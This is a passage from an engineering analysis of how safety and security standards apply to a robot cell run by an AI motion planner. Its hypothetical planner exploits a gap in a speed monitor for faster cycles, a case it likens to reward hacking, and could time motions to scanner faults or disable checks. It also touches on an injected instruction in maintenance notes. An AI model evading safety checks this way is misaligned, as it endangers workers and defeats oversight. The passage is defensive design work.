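This wording suits a planner because the planner is part of the control system, and an action can be unauthorised without being malevolent. The clause also requires particular attention to abnormal or infrequent modes of operation, such as the fast elbow swing. According to a note, engineers should consider whether a safety function could create a new hazard when it activates, which would cover a protective stop that leaves a blank hanging over the worker.

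The shortcut still might not qualify as unauthorised, because the planner had permission for every command. IEC 61508 also requires engineers to identify the hazards, but if they find a foreseeable security threat, it only recommends that they analyse it and look for vulnerabilities, and it refers them to IEC 62443 for both tasks. The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve cybersecurity. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, requires a security risk assessment and includes unintended events resulting from human error, but it does not apply to a robot cell.

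### Separate analyses under IEC TR 63069

IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually called IEC TR 63069, is a technical report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It assigns work under IEC 61508 to a "safety domain" and work under IEC 62443 to a "security domain". Each domain has its own risk assessment, and both assessments form part of a higher-level one that includes a trade-off analysis.

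The table of contents lists foreseeable misuse under safety, and the prevention of malevolent and unauthorised actions under security. On this division, security engineers would deal with the injected instruction, and safety engineers would treat the misreading as an ordinary hazard. The shortcut does not clearly fit either category, since nobody misused the machine and the planner kept to its permissions.

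A "security environment" connects safety and security. IEC defines it as an area "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, writes that in practice security engineers assess the threats and choose countermeasures, and safety engineers then do their own analysis assuming that security is assured.

Under the arrangement, safety engineers do not have to become security experts, and writers of safety specifications can leave security to others. For example, a safety specification from the OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, sets no security requirements and instead calls for a threat analysis of the final application.

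Ladkin objects that nobody has to check whether the security assessment is complete. Suppose the security engineers for the example cell list criminals and careless employees but not the planner. Even if every countermeasure they choose works, the safety engineers will be wrong to assume that the cell is secure. Ladkin prefers the approach of the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, in which the description of the security environment names the threats and threat agents, so safety engineers could see that the planner was missing. Ladkin made these comments shortly before IEC published the report, but Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, still called the report's notion of a security environment overly strong.

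Unlike IEC TS 63074, IEC TR 63069 reproduces the note on inside attacks from part 1-1 of IEC 62443. However, the definition of "attack" that the note accompanies requires a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate a security policy. The speed monitor is a safety function, not a security service, and few factories would have a security policy that limits the speed of a robot's elbow joint.

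### What the guidance on AI adds

ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report covers the arrangement in the example cell, where conventional safety functions protect people from equipment that an AI system controls.

TR 5469 gives an example scheme that grades uses of AI from A to D. At levels A and B, the AI is part of a safety-related system or helps engineers develop one. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have separated the two sufficiently and control the AI's behaviour.

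Level C fits the planner better than level D, which an integrator might claim because the cell has a separate safety controller. The report's example of level C is AI that changes the "demand rate", meaning how often a safety function has to act. The planner changes this rate whenever it decides how fast the arm moves or how close it works to people.

The choice has large consequences. At level D, existing safety standards are enough for any kind of AI, even one that continues learning in service. At level C, the requirements depend on how well engineers can verify the technology:

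| Class of AI technology | Requirements at level C |
|---|---|
| I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards | Existing standards |
| II: existing standards cover it only partly, but additional methods can make up the difference | Existing standards plus those methods |
| III: no known methods can achieve the properties it needs | No suitable set of requirements known when the report appeared |

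Deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. If the planner's model is in class III, the integrator has no recognised way to show that it is safe enough at level C. This is a good reason to separate the planner properly from the safety functions, but it also tempts the integrator to claim level D too readily.

TR 5469 treats the injected instruction and the shortcut as different kinds of problem. It distinguishes malicious inputs that break software from those that make a model produce a wrong output while the software runs normally. The supplier's sentence is the second kind, and the report considers existing security standards insufficient for such inputs. However, the report covers only how to keep equipment safe despite such a threat, not how to control the malevolent action itself.

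The shortcut most closely matches *reward hacking*, in which an AI system finds a solution that scores well but violates assumptions about the real situation. In the report's example, a system rewarded for detecting people follows them with its sensors and may miss critical events elsewhere. The Bureau of Indian Standards text discusses reward hacking under learning from the environment, separately from malicious inputs, so an engineer following that text would treat the shortcut as a design problem.

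TS 22440, the technical specification planned to succeed TR 5469, will contain requirements but still appears to be in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German catalogue entry, lists part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI says part 3 includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, so it could settle who should deal with a planner's shortcuts, but neither catalogue description mentions an AI system as a source of threats.

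### Who deals with each event

On the definitions above, the three events would probably divide as follows:

| Event | Discipline responsible | What both disciplines could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Functional safety | Someone may have caused the misreading on purpose |
| Injected instruction | Security, with safety engineers responsible for the suspended load | The load needs an interlock even if a filter removes hostile text |
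| Shortcut | Functional safety, because the speed monitor's specification is incomplete | The planner may look for more gaps of the same kind |

As at Oldsmar, an error and an attack could leave much the same evidence. Poor lighting can make a model misread an object, but so can stickers on the object, and the changes to an image that mislead a model are often too small for people to notice. A safety engineer investigating the misreading might improve the camera's lighting and close the investigation, and security engineers would not hear about it unless someone told them.

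A security engineer might respond to the injected instruction by filtering the maintenance notes and reporting the problem as solved. A safety engineer who assumes security is assured would then have no reason to fit an interlock that keeps the gripper closed above the walkway. The blank could still fall there because of a misreading or an instruction that got through the filter.

The shortcut is the most likely of the three to go unaddressed. Security engineers see no unauthorised access, and safety engineers might find the gap in the speed monitor but decide that the arm will rarely make the motion that exposes it.

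### One motion in a million

Suppose that one in a million of the arm's possible motions exposes the gap, and that the planner makes 1,000 motions a day. If it chooses motions without regard to the gap, the average wait is:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years

The chance of reaching the gap within a year is about 31%. At 2,400 motions a day, the average wait falls to about 14 months. An injury also requires a worker to be approaching the arm at that moment, so a safety engineer might accept the risk.

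But planners compare options, and the motion that exposes the gap is also quick. The next table is based on the assumptions that this motion is always the quickest available and that the planner draws its candidates at random from all possible motions.

| How the planner chooses each motion | Average wait before it reaches the gap |
|---|---|
| Takes the first candidate | 1,000 days |
| Takes the quickest of 100 candidates | 10 days |
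| Takes the quickest of 10,000 candidates | About 100 motions, or a tenth of a day |
| Works out where the gap is and aims for it | One motion |

The one-in-a-million figure measures how common such motions are, not how often a planner will choose them. Conventional path-planning software that minimises time could find the same shortcut without malice or any understanding of the safety controller. A planner that understands how the speed monitor works could find it without trial and error and use it on every later part.

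Testing offers limited reassurance. To be 95% confident that the motion occurs less than once in a million motions, an engineer would need to observe about three million without seeing it, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. A simulator could be much faster, but the result would still hold only while the planner keeps choosing motions in the same way. A new model or a tighter production target could change how it chooses.

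#### Why performance level d does not help

Integrators often specify performance level d for a robot's safety functions. Under ISO 13849-1, this level corresponds to between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. At the higher rate, a safety function running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 114 years.

The speed monitor's failure rate describes how often its parts fail in a way that stops it from working. When the planner takes the shortcut, all of those parts are working. The monitor correctly measures the gripper's speed as below the limit and lets the arm continue. A second sensor on the gripper would lower the failure rate, but it would give the same correct reading and the arm would still continue. ISO 13849-1 also calls for measures against systematic failures, but these do not make the failure rate account for the shortcut.

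Chosen inputs can also undermine calculations that include how often a safety function has to act. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a chemical reactor that experience suggests will overheat no more than once a year. If malicious interference makes it overheat daily, the safety analysis may no longer be valid. A shutdown function that fails once in every 100 demands would fail about once a century with one demand a year, but about every 100 days with one demand a day.

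Even this calculation assumes that the planner does not deliberately time demands to coincide with failures. If the safety controller reports a scanner fault on a network that the planner can read, the planner could choose its fastest motions while the scanner is not working. The safety controller would prevent this if it stopped the arm on detecting the fault.

### Arguments for the threat label

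Engineers can call the planner a threat without establishing whether it intended to get round the speed monitor or was only optimising for short cycle times, because the definitions of a threat in IEC TS 63074 and of a threat source in IEC 62443-3-2 do not require a motive. The definition of an attack does require a deliberate act, so listing the planner as a threat source is safer than describing each incident as an attack.

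Critics could point out that safety engineers do not need a motive either, because they can treat a failure as systematic whatever caused it. But someone has to find the failure first. A reviewer who expects an adversary is more likely to find it, because they will ask which motions the speed monitor fails to cover and whether any of them save time.

Treating the planner as a threat agent also means that engineers no longer assume dangerous demands arrive at random. For each gap, they would ask whether the planner could reach it, instead of how often it would do so by chance. In the example, they would assume that a dangerous demand comes on the next motion instead of once in 2.7 years.

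Safety engineering already has methods that do this without reference to attackers. TR 5469 describes supervisors that keep a machine within a region calculated to be safe even under the worst command in a defined range. A conventional controller takes over before the machine can leave that region. For the arm, the calculation would have to include the elbow's speed and stopping distance. An integrator who used such a supervisor would get much of the benefit of labelling the planner a threat, as long as the planner could not change the supervisor's settings.

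### Arguments against it

#### It may excuse the manufacturer

Calling the planner an attacker could let a manufacturer present itself as a victim. After an accident, the manufacturer might say that the cell was well designed and the planner defeated it, much as a company blames hackers for a leak of customer data. The label could also lead to the wrong repair. A security team might suspend the planner's account, restore an earlier version of the model and restart production with the elbow still unmonitored.

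This objection is the strongest of the three, but it applies only if the threat label is used alone. The manufacturer chose the planner and put it in the cell, so listing it as a threat source is an admission that its misbehaviour was foreseeable. The Machinery Regulation's rule on logic errors would still apply. An integrator can keep the planner on the threat list and guard against the wrong repair by also recording a systematic fault for every gap the planner could use, with a named engineer responsible for the design change.

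#### Nobody can estimate the likelihood

*The Notion of Security Risk* explains that safety engineers ideally want a risk analysis to give the expected loss, which requires a probability as well as a severity. Nobody knows the probability that a planner will seek out gaps in a speed monitor, even after the agent incidents of 2026. A code of practice from the engineering institution IET lists the difference between quantitative and qualitative estimates of likelihood among the difficulties that arise where safety and security overlap.

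But calling the misbehaviour a design fault does not give it a probability either. IEC 61508 accepts that nobody can accurately quantify systematic failures, and engineers manage them without a failure rate. Draft EN 50742 goes further by telling designers to ignore the probability of an attempted attack. An integrator can do the same by assuming that the planner will find any gap within its reach and basing the level of protection on how badly someone could be hurt.

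#### Costs rise

Assuming that the planner will find any safety gap is expensive for integrators. Consider a gap that only one motion in a billion exposes. A planner that chose 1,000 motions a day at random would reach it about once in 2,700 years, and few integrators would pay to close it. If they have to assume that the planner will find it, they must close it and every other rare gap that could injure someone, and spend more time looking for such gaps.

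However, one measure can close many gaps. A monitored speed limit on every joint would deal with the elbow and similar motions that nobody has thought of. Restricting the planner to tested routes would remove most of its remaining choices but make it less flexible. TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can make an AI component imitate the limiter.

An integrator short of money could first close the gaps that would save the planner time, since a planner under pressure to produce parts is most likely to use those. This ranking depends on how well the integrator understands what the planner is optimising. It would fail if the planner were pursuing some other unauthorised goal, so it does not justify leaving the other gaps open.

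### Analysing unsafe control actions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) lets engineers begin without first classifying the misbehaviour as a design fault or an attack. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes it as a hazard analysis technique that includes accidents in which components interact unsafely although none of them has failed. The shortcut is an accident of this kind. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* explains that traditional models begin with the failure of one component, which then causes others to fail.

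Young and Leveson presented STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA for security, in 2013. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, they write that the fundamental challenge for security professionals is preventing losses, which is also the aim of safety engineers. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* counts both inadvertent and intentional events as causes of loss. Her definition of a hazard assumes worst-case environmental conditions and does not include likelihood.

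In the example cell, engineers would work through four steps:

1. *Name the losses and hazards.* The main loss is an injury to the worker. One hazard is an arm that cannot stop before the worker reaches it.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The operator and the production software give the planner its tasks. The planner commands the robot controller, which moves the arm, and the safety controller can stop it.
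3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each command, engineers consider the ways in which giving it or withholding it could create a hazard.
4. *Work out the scenarios.* Engineers ask how each unsafe action could come about and what would prevent it.

The third step uses four standard questions. The table applies them to the planner's command to move the arm.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
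|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | The arm stays above the walkway with a blank |
| The planner gives it when it creates a hazard | The arm swings its elbow too fast to stop in time |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The arm enters the milling machine before the door is fully open |
| It ends too soon or continues too long | The arm stops short of the table and leaves the blank over the walkway |

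None of these entries depends on why the planner acted. Engineers can use the second entry to derive a rule that no part of the arm may exceed the speed used to calculate the minimum distance to people. The rule protects the worker whether the cause is a misreading, an injected instruction or a deliberate shortcut. It also gives the integrator a specific design change to make, which a threat list alone does not.

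The cause still matters in STPA's fourth step, when engineers decide how to enforce each rule. A speed check on the industrial computer might be enough to catch a misreading. But a planner taking a deliberate shortcut might switch the check off if it can run code on that computer, so the check has to run on the safety controller to guard against this. Engineers who list only mistakes as scenarios could write the right rule but enforce it in the wrong place. STPA-Sec is supposed to prevent this by adding intentional scenarios, but engineers still have to consider the planner as a possible source of them.

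STPA-Sec also does not produce a performance level or a security level, so the integrator still has to use the existing standards to decide how dependable the speed check must be. It leaves out matters unrelated to safety, such as keeping the cell's camera images private. The four questions do not by themselves reveal that the monitor ignores the elbow, so someone who knows how the arm moves has to take part in the analysis.
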